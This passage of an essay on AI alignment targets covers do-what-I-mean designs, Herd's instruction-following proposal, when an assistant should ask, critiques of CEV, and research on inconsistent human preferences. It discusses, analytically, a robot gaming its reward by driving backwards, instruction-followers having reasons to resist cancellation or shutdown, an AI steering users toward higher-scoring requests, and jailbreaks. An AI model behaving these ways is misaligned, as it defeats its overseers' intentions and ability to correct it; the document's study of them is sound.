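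This definition is deliberately narrow. It separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out what the right thing is, and leaves much of the working out to the AI. Christiano thinks that many of the problems he excludes are much less urgent and probably need completely different techniques. He also admits that the definition is very imprecise, and that "what H wants" is even more of a problem than "trying". H wants apples today, and may also want to be the kind of person who eats fruit. So the definition doesn't really specify whether the AI should follow H's intention or H's considered wish. An AI that meets the definition can still be useful before anyone settles that question, provided it asks when it should.

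A machine that acts on what people mean would treat an instruction as a clue to what they want. The Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* gives an example of a machine that didn't. A programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into the furniture, so he set up a system that rewarded it for speed and penalised it when its front bumper hit something. The robot started driving backwards, which avoided the penalty.

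Shah (2018), in *Do what I mean vs do what I say*, describes an alternative called Inverse Reward Design. The AI treats the reward function that the programmer wrote as evidence about the one he really had in mind, and considers several candidates. For the vacuum cleaner, there might be two. Perhaps he minds only collisions at the front, or perhaps he minds all collisions and wrote about the front because that is where the bumper is. With some invented scores, the choice looks like this:

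| Behaviour | Score if he minds only front collisions | Score if he minds all collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Drive backwards, fast | 10 | −10 |
| Drive forwards, carefully | 6 | 6 |

If the two candidates are equally likely, driving backwards scores 0 on average and driving forwards scores 6. The machine should drive backwards only if it is more than 80% sure that the programmer meant exactly what he wrote.

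This works only if the right answer is among the candidates. Suppose the programmer mainly wants the machine not to wake his baby, and neither candidate mentions noise. More evidence will only make the machine more confident in one of two wrong answers. Shah points out that the results can be arbitrarily bad, so he suggests putting a "do what we say" layer on top of a "do what we mean" core. Literal obedience works badly for tasks like vacuuming, but it is what people want when they tell an AI to shut down. With this layer, the AI obeys that command even when the core is completely sure that it knows what they want and that they are making a mistake.

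Shah had also proposed that a system does what we mean if it pursues something hidden from it rather than something written down. He later called this definition flawed. A machine that bets on a face-down card also pursues something hidden, but it isn't acting on what anyone means. Whether a system does what we mean depends on how the hidden thing is connected to what the system can observe, such as what people say and do.

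### Do what I mean, and check

The researcher Seth Herd makes the most developed case for an AI that sticks to instructions. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Herd, 2024) explains his proposal, "do-what-I-mean-and-check", by describing a good employee. When her boss asks for a report for the first time, she tells him which report she will prepare, where she will get the figures and when she will finish. If he tells her to sell more of one product, she won't do it by ruining the sales of another, since he might not want that. If he tells her to set up a European division, she brings him possible plans before she commits the budget to one.

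An employee may be quite certain that her boss, deep down, wants a holiday, but she still doesn't clear his calendar for a month without asking. Herd's proposal differs most clearly here from an AI that learns people's underlying wants and acts on them. Herd's AI would learn what you tend to mean by what you say, and do that. Its only basic goal would be to keep taking and following instructions.

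Doing what someone means still requires knowing about human values. The employee has to know that her boss cares about the other product, and to understand everything he means, she would have to know nearly everything he cares about. But she doesn't have to act on all of it. For example, she can know about the holiday and do nothing about it until he brings it up.

Herd thinks this avoids what may be the hardest part of designing an AI's goals. Nobody knows what we should want a superintelligence to do with the distant future, or how to write it down precisely enough. An AI that follows instructions can be useful while people work on that. Its goal can also be coherent when its user's preferences are not. Herd's earlier post *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI* calls doing what somebody means by what he says "a perfectly coherent goal". The academic with the three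 contracts has no best option, but if he says "accept C", the AI can ask whether he is sure and then accept C, though he may later regret it.

The other advantage is that people can correct the AI. They can tell it to stop, ask how it would interpret an order before giving it, and retrain it if they dislike the answer. If it already follows instructions roughly correctly, it can help them improve how well it does so. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* requires much more of programmers, who have to make the initial procedure good enough before they hand over control.

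*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes a related argument. If an AI pursues its own long-term goals extremely hard, even a minor flaw in them could be a serious problem. Following instructions safely doesn't depend on getting such goals right, so it leaves much more room for error.

Herd's argument assumes that months or years will pass between AI that is about as capable as people and AI that is far beyond them. If the change happened much faster, he thinks the scheme might be too dangerous to try. His argument also assumes that the AI is at least sort of trying to do as it is told, and an AI could understand an instruction without trying to follow it.

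Herd (2025) was less optimistic than he had been a year earlier about how easy it would be to align an AI by having it follow instructions. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* points out that a system trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to prevent anyone from giving it another. If you send it to fetch coffee, for example, it has a reason to stop you from cancelling the request. Making the *next* instruction its top priority would instead give it a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't follow any instructions after that.

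He suggests a ranked list of standing orders:

1. Shut down if told to.
2. Stay open to new instructions.
3. Carry out the current one.

Herd himself thinks this feels like a clumsy hack, but he expects developers might try it anyway, since language models are already fairly good at balancing several priorities. Still, the proposal shows that obedience doesn't automatically make an AI correctable, so designers have to build that in deliberately.

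### When should it ask?

An AI that checked every decision with its user would be too annoying to use. Christiano thinks an aligned assistant would decide whether to ask if the user prefers apples or oranges by considering how important the choice is to the user, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be.

A simple formula can combine these. It is the writer's own and leaves out a good deal. Let p be the probability that the AI has understood the instruction correctly, L the loss if it acts on a wrong reading, and c the cost of asking. Acting straight away loses (1 − p)L on average. If asking always clears up the misunderstanding, the AI should ask when

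(1 − p)L > c

Suppose a mistake is a thousand times as bad as having to answer a question, so that L = 1000 and c = 1.

| Chance of a correct reading | Average loss from acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 1 | Ask |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1 | No difference |
| 99.999999% | 0.00001 | 1 | Act |

If misreading an instruction does 1,000 times as much harm as interrupting someone with a question, an AI that is 99% sure what the person meant does ten times as much expected harm by acting without asking as it would by asking. When it is 99.999999% sure, the interruption does 100,000 times as much harm as it is expected to prevent.

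The figures of 99% and 99.999999% come from Arbital, where Yudkowsky warns of a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which an AI almost always understands its user but occasionally gets something very wrong. By then, the user has stopped paying attention. The user may also be tempted to skip the checks altogether while they are still needed.

The two AIs are easy to confuse because their behavior looks much the same. Someone who watches the 99% AI carry out a hundred unrelated instructions has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no mistakes, and could then easily conclude that it never makes any.

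Questions also become less useful when the user grows complacent. Suppose he has got so used to clicking "yes" that he catches only one misunderstanding in twenty. For the 99% AI, a question now prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than the burden of asking. Under the formula, the AI should stop asking, although it is wrong just as often as before. It would be better to ask less about trivial things, so that the user still reads the questions that matter.

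An AI also needs to ask less if it can easily reverse what it has done. Teitelman let users undo corrections, which lowers L, the loss from a mistake. Deleting files is harder to reverse. If losing the whole disk is 100,000 times as bad as answering a question, DWIM should have asked before deleting anything unless it was at least 99.999% sure, and had good reason to be. If a question has a loss of 1 and a mistake has a loss of 1,000, an AI that thinks it is right 99.99% of the time, but is really right 99% of the time, will calculate an average loss of 0.1 and go ahead when the true figure is 10.

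The formula also leaves out the downside of a correct guess. The boss who wants a holiday would dislike having the decision made for him even if the employee guessed right. If his annoyance would be worse than the inconvenience of asking, she should ask, however certain she is. Checking guards against misunderstanding, and it also leaves the decision with the person entitled to make it.

### Whose intentions?

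Suppose Fred asks the AI to help him murder Steve. The AI asks whether he means it, and he does. An AI following CEV would not help, because the murder isn't part of Fred's volition. An AI that only does what Fred means has no such reason to refuse. It could warn him that he might regret it, but it would help if he still wanted to go ahead.

The main objection to stopping at intention is that the people giving the instructions may be unreliable, and Herd takes it seriously. In his 2025 post he calls human beings "notoriously unreliable systems" on which to base anyone's safety, since their instructions may be foolish, accidentally catastrophic or deliberately malicious. In 2024 he wrote that the most likely outcome was that we would solve the technical problem and fail at the social one. People might fight over whom the AI obeys, and he notes that vicious people seem to have been over-represented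 among leaders historically. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) is more hopeful about technology in general. Its author believes that we can build AIs that follow the words and intent of our instructions, but he doesn't think this guarantees a good outcome.

In 2025, Herd described companies as training a model to predict text, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. This is different from training it to do whatever anybody means. He suspects that the training to follow instructions may already have the strongest influence on the model, because a company probably wouldn't release one that often ignored its users.

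Refusals would help Steve, but they complicate the proposal. Herd worries that a system with several goals, able to remember its own conclusions about how they fit together, could develop in ways its designers didn't expect. Refusals also depend on the model resisting "jailbreaks", prompts that get it to do what it would normally refuse. Herd thought in 2025 that every language model was vulnerable to them, and that more emphasis on obedience would make a model more likely to obey people who shouldn't be giving it orders. To refuse sensibly in cases less obvious than murder, a model also has to weigh what its user wants against the harm to others, so it still needs some human values, which somebody has to choose.

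Herd's reply is mostly to keep the number of people in control small and hope that they grow wiser. He would limit such AI to one system or a few, probably under governments, and points out that the United States and Russia cooperated to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The people in charge would have a lot at stake and take it increasingly seriously. The increasingly intelligent AI would also advise them, and it could predict the results of a major order before carrying it out.

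An AI that faithfully does what people mean can advise those who want to do well by others and don't know how, but it will also tell a dictator how to stay in power if he wants to know. Herd doesn't claim to have solved this problem. He thinks pausing development entirely would probably be wiser, but that giving an AI human values on the first attempt is harder than making it obedient, and that developers are likely to try obedience whether or not anyone recommends it. These seem fair reasons to study the proposal, but its safety depends almost entirely on who gives the orders.

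In the longer run, Herd would use an obedient AI to help people work out how to give a later one good values. The first AI would only have to follow instructions well enough to do that. Yudkowsky also thinks programmers may need an intermediate AI before they can attempt CEV. On Arbital he places it at the DWIKIM level, and the programmers would simply tell it to do CEV. It could work out what they meant by "extrapolate", or ask them. If it misunderstood them, it would then misunderstand what humanity wants.

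## The case against aiming at preferences at all

Fred now has the diamond and has written a business plan. He will sell the diamond, borrow against his house, buy a fishing boat and live on what he catches in his bay. The fish there are nearly gone, which he would know if he had looked up recent catches. He pastes the plan into an AI assistant and asks it to say the plan is brilliant.

An AI that did what Fred meant might check that he wanted only praise, and then praise him. An AI that served his considered wish would tell him about the fish, because a better-informed Fred would want to know. Both aim to give Fred something he wants or would want. Several groups of researchers think this is the wrong aim, though they disagree about what should replace it. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) mentions bad business plans. For the other groups, we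 have to infer what they would have the AI tell Fred from their general principles.

### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues begin by observing that a preference only ranks one option above another, such as praise above criticism. People base these rankings on reasons that involve concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, which both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call such concepts "thick", and call a bare notion like "better" a "thin" concept.

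They model a decision in three stages. A person judges the options by several standards, weighs those judgements against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing fails. For example, she might have to choose between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without thinking them equally good.

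Reasons also matter because an AI will face options it hasn't seen a person choose between. Suppose Fred would rather have the boat than a job in the harbour office. If that is because he likes working outdoors, he might enjoy being a park ranger. If it is because he wants to be his own boss, he might prefer to open a shop. His ranking is consistent with either reason, so the AI can't work out from the ranking alone which to suggest.

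In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to institutions. Preferences inferred from behaviour mix what people value with impulses, addictions and social pressure, and more information about what people value is lost as it passes from users to companies and markets. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score in a recommendation system, then a count of daily users at the company, then quarterly revenue in the market. Edelman and colleagues want to align this whole chain of systems and institutions, the "full stack" of the title, with what people value.

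Their substitute is a "thick model of value", which records the structure that a ranking leaves out. For Fred, with some invented details, the difference might look like this:

| | A ranking | A thick model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | He prefers the boat to the money. | He wants the boat in order to support his family, and working at sea is part of the life he wants. |
| Passing wants | He prefers praise to criticism. | He wants praise tonight, but has wanted to provide for his family for years. |
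| Shared norms | He prefers borrowing to waiting. | He and his wife agreed not to risk the house without talking about it. |
| Changes of mind | He used to prefer a shop to a boat. | He changed his mind out of envy of his brother, which he does not think a good reason. |

An AI with the thick model could tell that Fred's request for praise matters less to him than his family's income. It would tell him about the fish and explain why they matter for what he is trying to do. It might also ask whether he has talked to his wife.

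Economists have tried to repair preferences instead, for example by ignoring choices made under the influence of addiction. Edelman and colleagues object that each repair requires a judgement from outside the theory. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information, or which circumstances disqualify a choice.

Interpreting "knew more" in CEV requires similar judgements, but the objection is weaker against CEV than against the economists' theory. Yudkowsky's AI would examine people's reasons as well as their choices, which is how it would learn that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred. It would also correct people by their own standards. So CEV could start from a thick model.

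One difficulty with thick models is that somebody has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues compare their constraints to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. But people disagree much more about whether hours of scrolling can be real connection than about whether a string of words is a sentence. Edelman and colleagues also describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

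### The standards of a good assistant

Knowing all Fred's values would not always settle what to do for him, because values change. If he changes his mind after learning something, an AI can reasonably follow the better-informed view. But his values might also drift, or he might deliberately take up a new way of life, and then neither the earlier nor the later Fred is better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the AI needs some standard besides his preferences.

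They propose the ideal of a good assistant, who

- remembers that she may have misjudged what the person wants;
- helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best;
- gives a person's values priority over his immediate requests, and lets those values change without manipulating them;
- respects other people, and may refuse to help harm them.

Such an assistant would probably tell Fred what is good about his plan, show him the catch figures, offer to look for other ways to earn a living at sea, and leave the decision to him. To do this, she needs to know how good assistants treat people who are about to risk their houses, but she doesn't have to predict what Fred would think after fifty more years of growing up.

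Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this but misdescribe it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare an AI's answers, and developers train it to produce the kind the raters score more highly. Developers often call these ratings preferences, but raters are usually applying a standard, such as how well a reply follows the instructions. A rater who has no interest in fishing can still recognise a good review of Fred's plan. But if Fred rates the reply himself, he may just reward the AI for agreeing with him.

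Scores can cause trouble even when each one is sensible. Suppose an AI tries to maximise its total score over many exchanges:

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

Here s is the situation and c is the context, such as the user's current instruction. Suppose an AI scores 9 for praising a plan when asked to and 5 for fixing a plan when asked to (the numbers are invented). It then gains 4 points whenever it persuades a user to ask for praise instead of help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building AIs that rank outcomes within a context but have no preference between contexts, though they say it is unclear how to engineer this at scale.

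Who should set the standards? One traditional answer is to add up everybody's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, an AI that respects unanimous preferences has to rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Each U on the right represents one person's preferences, and each w is that person's weight, which somebody would have to choose. The proof assumes that everybody's preferences, and the AI's, fit the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The preferences of a person who can't compare poverty with a lack of freedom don't fit them.

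Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have the people affected by each kind of AI negotiate standards for it, much as drivers need a highway code but don't need to agree about where to go. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up those answers would favour the AI, while a negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto. Fred's bank is also affected by what his assistant does, and might insist that it never help him hide the catch figures.

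### Living with disagreement

Some disagreements may have no solution that everyone could accept. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes CEV as perhaps the purest version of the mistaken idea that humanity has a hidden common goal, which AI should help it find. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) names the assumption behind this idea the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which holds that rational people would end up agreeing if they had enough time and information and were free from bias and coercion.

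Leibo's group compares the assumption of convergence to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians who replaced that axiom got different geometries that were just as consistent, and one of them describes the surface of a sphere better than Euclid's does. The group suggests likewise dropping convergence and seeing what kind of AI safety results.

Without the axiom, the question becomes how people who will never agree can live together. A legislator can lose a vote and accept the result without changing her mind, because she accepts the rules of the legislature. Courts, conventions and habits of compromise do similar work elsewhere. The image of a quilt, which comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, is of very different patches that such arrangements stitch together. Leibo and colleagues want AI to fit into this patchwork, and give four principles:

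1. The AI should know a good deal about the setting it is in.
2. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the AI they use, within limits set by the wider society.
3. The AI should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.
4. Users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over it.

The reply Fred gets would then depend on where he asks. A comedy-writing app might write an absurd hymn to his genius, since its users understand the joke. A bank's assistant for loan applicants should start with the fish. An AI that sees only a pasted document can't tell these settings apart. According to Leibo and colleagues, this lack of context pushes developers towards replies bland enough to be acceptable in the strictest setting.

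But suppose Fred belongs to a club of hopeful entrepreneurs who cheer every plan and resent criticism. An AI that learns from their approval will learn to cheer every plan too. Leibo's group proposes letting the wider society limit local norms, but this helps only if somebody outside the club notices and objects. In 2024, Leibo and colleagues conceded that appropriate behaviour need not be good, since people once considered slavery appropriate.

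They also don't assume that communities will come to agree on questions of fact, because communities have different standards of evidence, although they allow that better information settles some disputes. This argument is weak in Fred's case, because his loan will fall due whatever the club counts as evidence about fish.

Part of Leibo and colleagues' criticism of CEV is mistaken. They take it to imply that all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, lack of thought, or impulses our best selves would reject. But Yudkowsky accepts that people's extrapolated wishes may disagree, and his AI acts only where they agree. They also retell his story about the al-Qaeda programmers as one in which the programmers and an atheist discover that they share a single extrapolated volition. In Yudkowsky's essay, the two sides might accept the same procedure, which people can do while expecting it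 to vindicate opposite values.

Two of the criticisms from Leibo's group are stronger. If an idealised agreement has authority over real people, whoever defines good reasoning can dismiss those who reason differently. And CEV leaves matters open where it finds no agreement, but people still have to share the bay. The group has something to offer those people, whether or not CEV would work where people do agree. It cites evidence that some disagreements survive more education and information, though nobody has observed reflection as long as the kind CEV imagines.

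### A floor under what people want

Kazeev and Phan think even coherent, sincerely held preferences often do harm. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly. An AI that faithfully represented those adults would help them hit their children.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. A person can believe that and hate it, so we can infer little from the figure about what Europeans want.

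Their substitute is a "floor" that AI should respect whatever its users prefer. They describe it as a constrained optimisation problem, which in simplified form is:

maximise competence(a), choosing only among actions a that are accurate, honest and lawful

Competence here means understanding the world well enough to solve the user's actual problem. The AI may not break a constraint to solve that problem, so it may not lie even when lying would work. Refusing to help satisfies every constraint but achieves nothing, so the AI should refuse only as a last resort. Within the constraints, the AI should adapt to people's values, for example by taking seriously how much a user's culture expects adults to support their parents.

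Their AI would judge Fred's plan by whether the business is likely to survive, and tell him that it isn't. Kazeev and Phan cite evidence that models trained for approval learn to agree with users. They consider a chatbot that praises a bad plan annoying, and an AI agent that helps carry it out destructive. A loan that the agent has already taken out for Fred is harder for him to ignore than a compliment.

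Honesty also rules out misleading Fred to discourage him. An AI that cared only about results might hide the plan's good points or invent extra dangers so that Fred gives up and keeps his house. Kazeev and Phan consider this the opposite of flattery and forbid both. The AI may choose what to emphasize and when to speak, as an honest doctor does. It may also help Fred write a persuasive pitch for investors, but it may not invent a satisfied customer for it.

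Even with the floor, the AI still needs to know what Fred wants. If he is sixty-four and would happily spend his savings on one last summer at sea, the plan may be good, even though the business will fail. Kazeev and Phan agree that the user's goal determines what counts as success. So their AI still pursues people's aims, but within limits that stay the same whatever those aims are.

They disagree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues about how to set such limits. If the people negotiating the standards consider bribery normal, the standards may well permit it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards requiring that nobody affected could reasonably reject a standard, and someone too poor to pay bribes seems to have a reasonable objection. But then the negotiators need a view of what is reasonable, and they can't get it just by asking what they all already accept.

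Kazeev and Phan object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", meaning that the final test of correctness is always what humanity would want. If idealised humanity approved of kindly lies, an AI following CEV would tell them. They defend the floor by arguing that accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules help with almost any goal. They also point out that CEV itself relies on accuracy and competence, because it depends on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and that developers can already test an AI for both.

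### Letting people choose their help

A floor on an AI's behavior rules out certain bad actions but doesn't specify what good the AI should do. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) compare alignment research to psychology, which for most of the twentieth century studied illness much more than living well. They want AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harm.

Laukkonen's group explains this with "attractors", states towards which a system tends to settle, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Training that only steers an AI away from bad attractors still allows many replies that are neither harmful nor very useful. For example, the AI could tell Fred, "Every business involves risk, and you may wish to consult an adviser." The group would add good attractors for the AI to move towards. They expect these to differ between people and cultures, so their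 account does not require everyone to converge on the same ones.

They also don't want an AI to decide for Fred what a good life is. They distinguish imposing goals on people from "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the AI to help him act in line with his higher-order goals. If Fred had asked his assistant to keep him to his plan of supporting his family, it would tell him about the fish and remind him why he had asked. If he had deliberately chosen an assistant that follows instructions without judging them, it might well just praise him.

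This comes closer to following preferences than the other substitutes do. Like Frankfurt's reluctant addict, Fred gets to say which of his wants should count. But he also chooses his assistant at a particular moment, perhaps in the same mood in which he asks for praise. If he can switch to a more flattering assistant whenever he likes, the guidance lasts only until he tires of it. If he can't, the AI is putting his earlier wish ahead of his current one, and that needs a justification.

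### Could people reject the substitutes too?

A defender of CEV can ask all these critics what an AI should do with a rule that everybody would reject if they were fully informed and had thought about it for years. Suppose the rule is that an assistant must never praise a plan it expects to fail. If the AI keeps the rule, it imposes something that nobody would endorse on reflection, but if it drops the rule for that reason, it is still letting people's considered wishes decide what it does.

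Several of the critics make this reply easier. Kazeev and Phan justify their floor as what people aspire to "when reflecting on the AI they would actually want to encounter". Edelman and colleagues distinguish real changes in a person's values from mere drift partly by asking whether that person would endorse the change on reflection. When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let an AI follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, which takes a modest version of the prediction that CEV requires. Leibo's group concedes least, because it never claims that a society's norms are correct. But that makes it harder for the group to explain what would be wrong with slavery in a society that had lived with it peacefully for centuries.

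It is difficult to defend any standard without appealing somewhere to what people would think on reflection, but it doesn't follow that an AI should work out the result of that reflection and act on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the procedure a system follows from the standard by which people judge it. For example, most football fans might prefer a different offside rule if they thought about it carefully, but a referee who enforced the rule he predicted they would prefer would still ruin the match. He should apply the existing rule, and the people who run the game can change it between seasons. People can revise the standards for AI assistants in the same way, without an AI predicting what they will conclude.

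People might decide on reflection that they don't want an AI to extrapolate their volition at all. Yudkowsky allows for this in CEV, since extrapolated humanity may replace the procedure. But if someone objects today, the objection counts only after the AI has extrapolated them, and their extrapolated self may no longer object.

The defender's reply is strongest when nobody could correct a mistake later. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish versions of the floor and let people challenge them, which is reasonable while developers can still retrain their systems. If a superintelligence enforced one version forever, the people who wrote that version would be in the position of the ancient Greeks, making their own opinions permanent. Kazeev and Phan would also keep the ban on lying even if idealised humanity approved of some lies. Honesty helps with almost any goal, but that doesn't justify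 the ban in the exceptional case where it doesn't help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer that no AI ever hold such a position. They want many systems with limited roles, and they think no developer who could realistically build a single AI to serve all humanity impartially has the incentive to do so. If they are right about how AI will develop, people can negotiate standards now and correct them as they go. If one system does end up with that much power, telling it to follow its standards won't be enough, because it will also need an instruction for what to do when people want to change them.

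## Are people's larger goals more coherent than their momentary choices?

Tonight Fred wants somebody to call his business plan brilliant, but for years he has also wanted to provide for his family. It seems obvious that an AI should serve the older wish. The reasoning is that people's larger goals are more consistent with one another than their passing whims are.

That thought combines three claims:

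1. Larger goals change less over time.
2. They conflict less with one another.
3. When a larger goal clashes with a momentary want, people side with the larger goal.

Any of these could be true without the others. Fred might want both a life at sea and dinner with his children every night, and keep wanting both for forty years. His goals would be very stable but wouldn't help an AI decide about the boat. Or his goals might fit together perfectly, but he might prefer an easy evening to all of them whenever anyone asked. Stability would let an AI plan ahead for him, and harmony would give it one direction to plan in. But it shouldn't put his family ahead of his vanity unless Fred would do the same.

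### Choosing in circles

Momentary choices are certainly inconsistent, though how badly depends on the kind of inconsistency. The psychologist Amos Tversky looked for circles like the one the academic got into with his three contracts. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
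| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky printed each prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so nobody could calculate exactly. Neighbouring gambles differed by only a sliver of black. He expected some people to ignore the sliver and take the bigger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. He expected the same people to choose e over a, because the difference in black between those two is too large to ignore. Each step is reasonable. An employer does much the same if he treats IQ scores within three points of each other as equal and then hires the more experienced candidate.

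Tversky tried this on 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight who seemed to show the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between each pair 20 times. Six of the eight made circular choices, five of them clearly enough to pass his statistical test. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. When Tversky explained transitivity afterwards, the students were almost certain that their choices had been transitive.

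Statisticians have argued about these eight people ever since. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, reviewed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and concluded that there was still no unambiguous evidence of circular preferences. One difficulty is that someone who changes her mind can appear to have circular preferences. Suppose she ranks three options A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Over a year she will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Yet her ranking on any given day is consistent, and an AI could act on it.

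*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 1985 reanalysis corrected an error in Tversky's test and left only one clear case among the eight, while more accurate methods now give three. In four later experiments with the same gambles, a little over 20% of participants showed strong evidence of circular choice. So some people do choose in circles on gambles designed to produce such choices, but most probably don't.

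### Prices and preferences

A different kind of inconsistency is much easier to produce. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students picked one bet from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should want at least as much money for it as for the risky one. But 127 of the 173 students set a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one.

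Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting down for the odds, but not far enough. A $16 prize therefore leads to a high price. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and the chance of winning counts for more. If that's right, the students worked out their answers to the two questions in different ways, rather than drawing both from a settled value for each bet.

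Carelessness about imaginary money doesn't fully explain the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested 14 more men individually, paid them their winnings, and asked every question three times, reminding them of their earlier answers before the last round. Six men still reversed whenever they had chosen the safe bet, and five more did so some of the time. In a follow-up, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they found the same thing in Las Vegas.

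The price people will pay can also depend on things unrelated to the goods. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments on this. In one, which *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* also describes, business students looked at wine, chocolates, books and computer equipment. They first said whether they would buy each item for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then said how much they would really pay. Students whose numbers fell in the lowest fifth valued one bottle of Côtes du Rhône at $8.64 on average, and those in the highest fifth at $27.91.

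After the first answer, though, the students would pay more for what they considered a better product, in reasonable proportion to the first price. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", and it did not fade as people gained experience with a product.

Of the findings here, this one should also most worry anyone who hopes for coherence in larger goals, because a person's valuations can fit together and still rest on an accident. Someone who drifts into accountancy at twenty because a cousin had a spare desk may spend forty years making choices that all make sense for an accountant. His goals would pass any test of consistency, even though he came to them by chance.

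### Do larger goals last?

There is fairly good evidence that people's values stay stable over time. In 2016 Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley reported on almost 4,000 New Zealand adults who had described their values over three years. For example, the people who gave the most weight to tradition at the start mostly still did so at the end. Michele Vecchione and colleagues found moderate to high stability among young Italians over eight years, at an age when many people leave home and start work.

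These studies measure where people stand relative to one another, so they would not detect a change that everyone shared, such as everybody coming to care less about wealth by the same amount. Some of the stability also comes from how larger goals are defined. An aim that Fred dropped after a week would not count as one, so larger goals are bound to outlast whims. Beyond that, the studies show that people do have such aims, and that a questionnaire can pick up roughly the same ones years later.

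People are less steady on single questions. In 2012 the Swedish psychologists Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked passers-by how far they agreed with a list of moral statements. The paper survey was rigged so that when participants turned the page and turned it back, two of the statements had changed to their opposites, while the participants' ratings stayed the same. The experimenters then asked them to explain their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Many argued fluently for the opposite of the view they had given a few minutes earlier.

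Expertise doesn't seem to cure this sort of thing. In 2015 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers versions of the trolley problem, in which one must decide whether to kill one person to save five. The philosophers' judgements depended on the order in which they saw the cases, and did so no less than those of other academics. A forced pause to think about the cases didn't help, and neither did having had a stable opinion beforehand. (A pause in a survey is a poor stand-in for years of reflection, of course.)

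All this can be reconciled with the long-term studies, because a questionnaire about values averages many answers, and a person's general outlook can last for decades while her position on any particular statement remains easy to change. An AI, though, has to act on particular matters. Knowing that Fred has cared about his family since he was twenty-five helps, but the AI still doesn't know what he thinks about borrowing against the house.

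### An apple next week, chocolate now

The best-studied clash between a larger goal and a momentary want is about time. Psychologists often describe how people discount later rewards with the formula

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the size of a reward, D is the delay, V is what the reward is worth to the person now, and k measures how impatient he is. This is called hyperbolic discounting because of the shape of its curve. Suppose k = 1 per day, which makes him very impatient but keeps the sums easy, and he must choose between 10 and a reward of 15 that comes one day later.

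| When he could have them | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 |
| In ten days or eleven | 10/11 = 0.91 | 15/12 = 1.25 |

He prefers to wait for the 15 when he is ten days away, but he takes the 10 on the day itself. His preference switches when the smaller reward is exactly one day off, at which point both rewards are worth 5 to him. He has learned nothing new, and he could have predicted the change.

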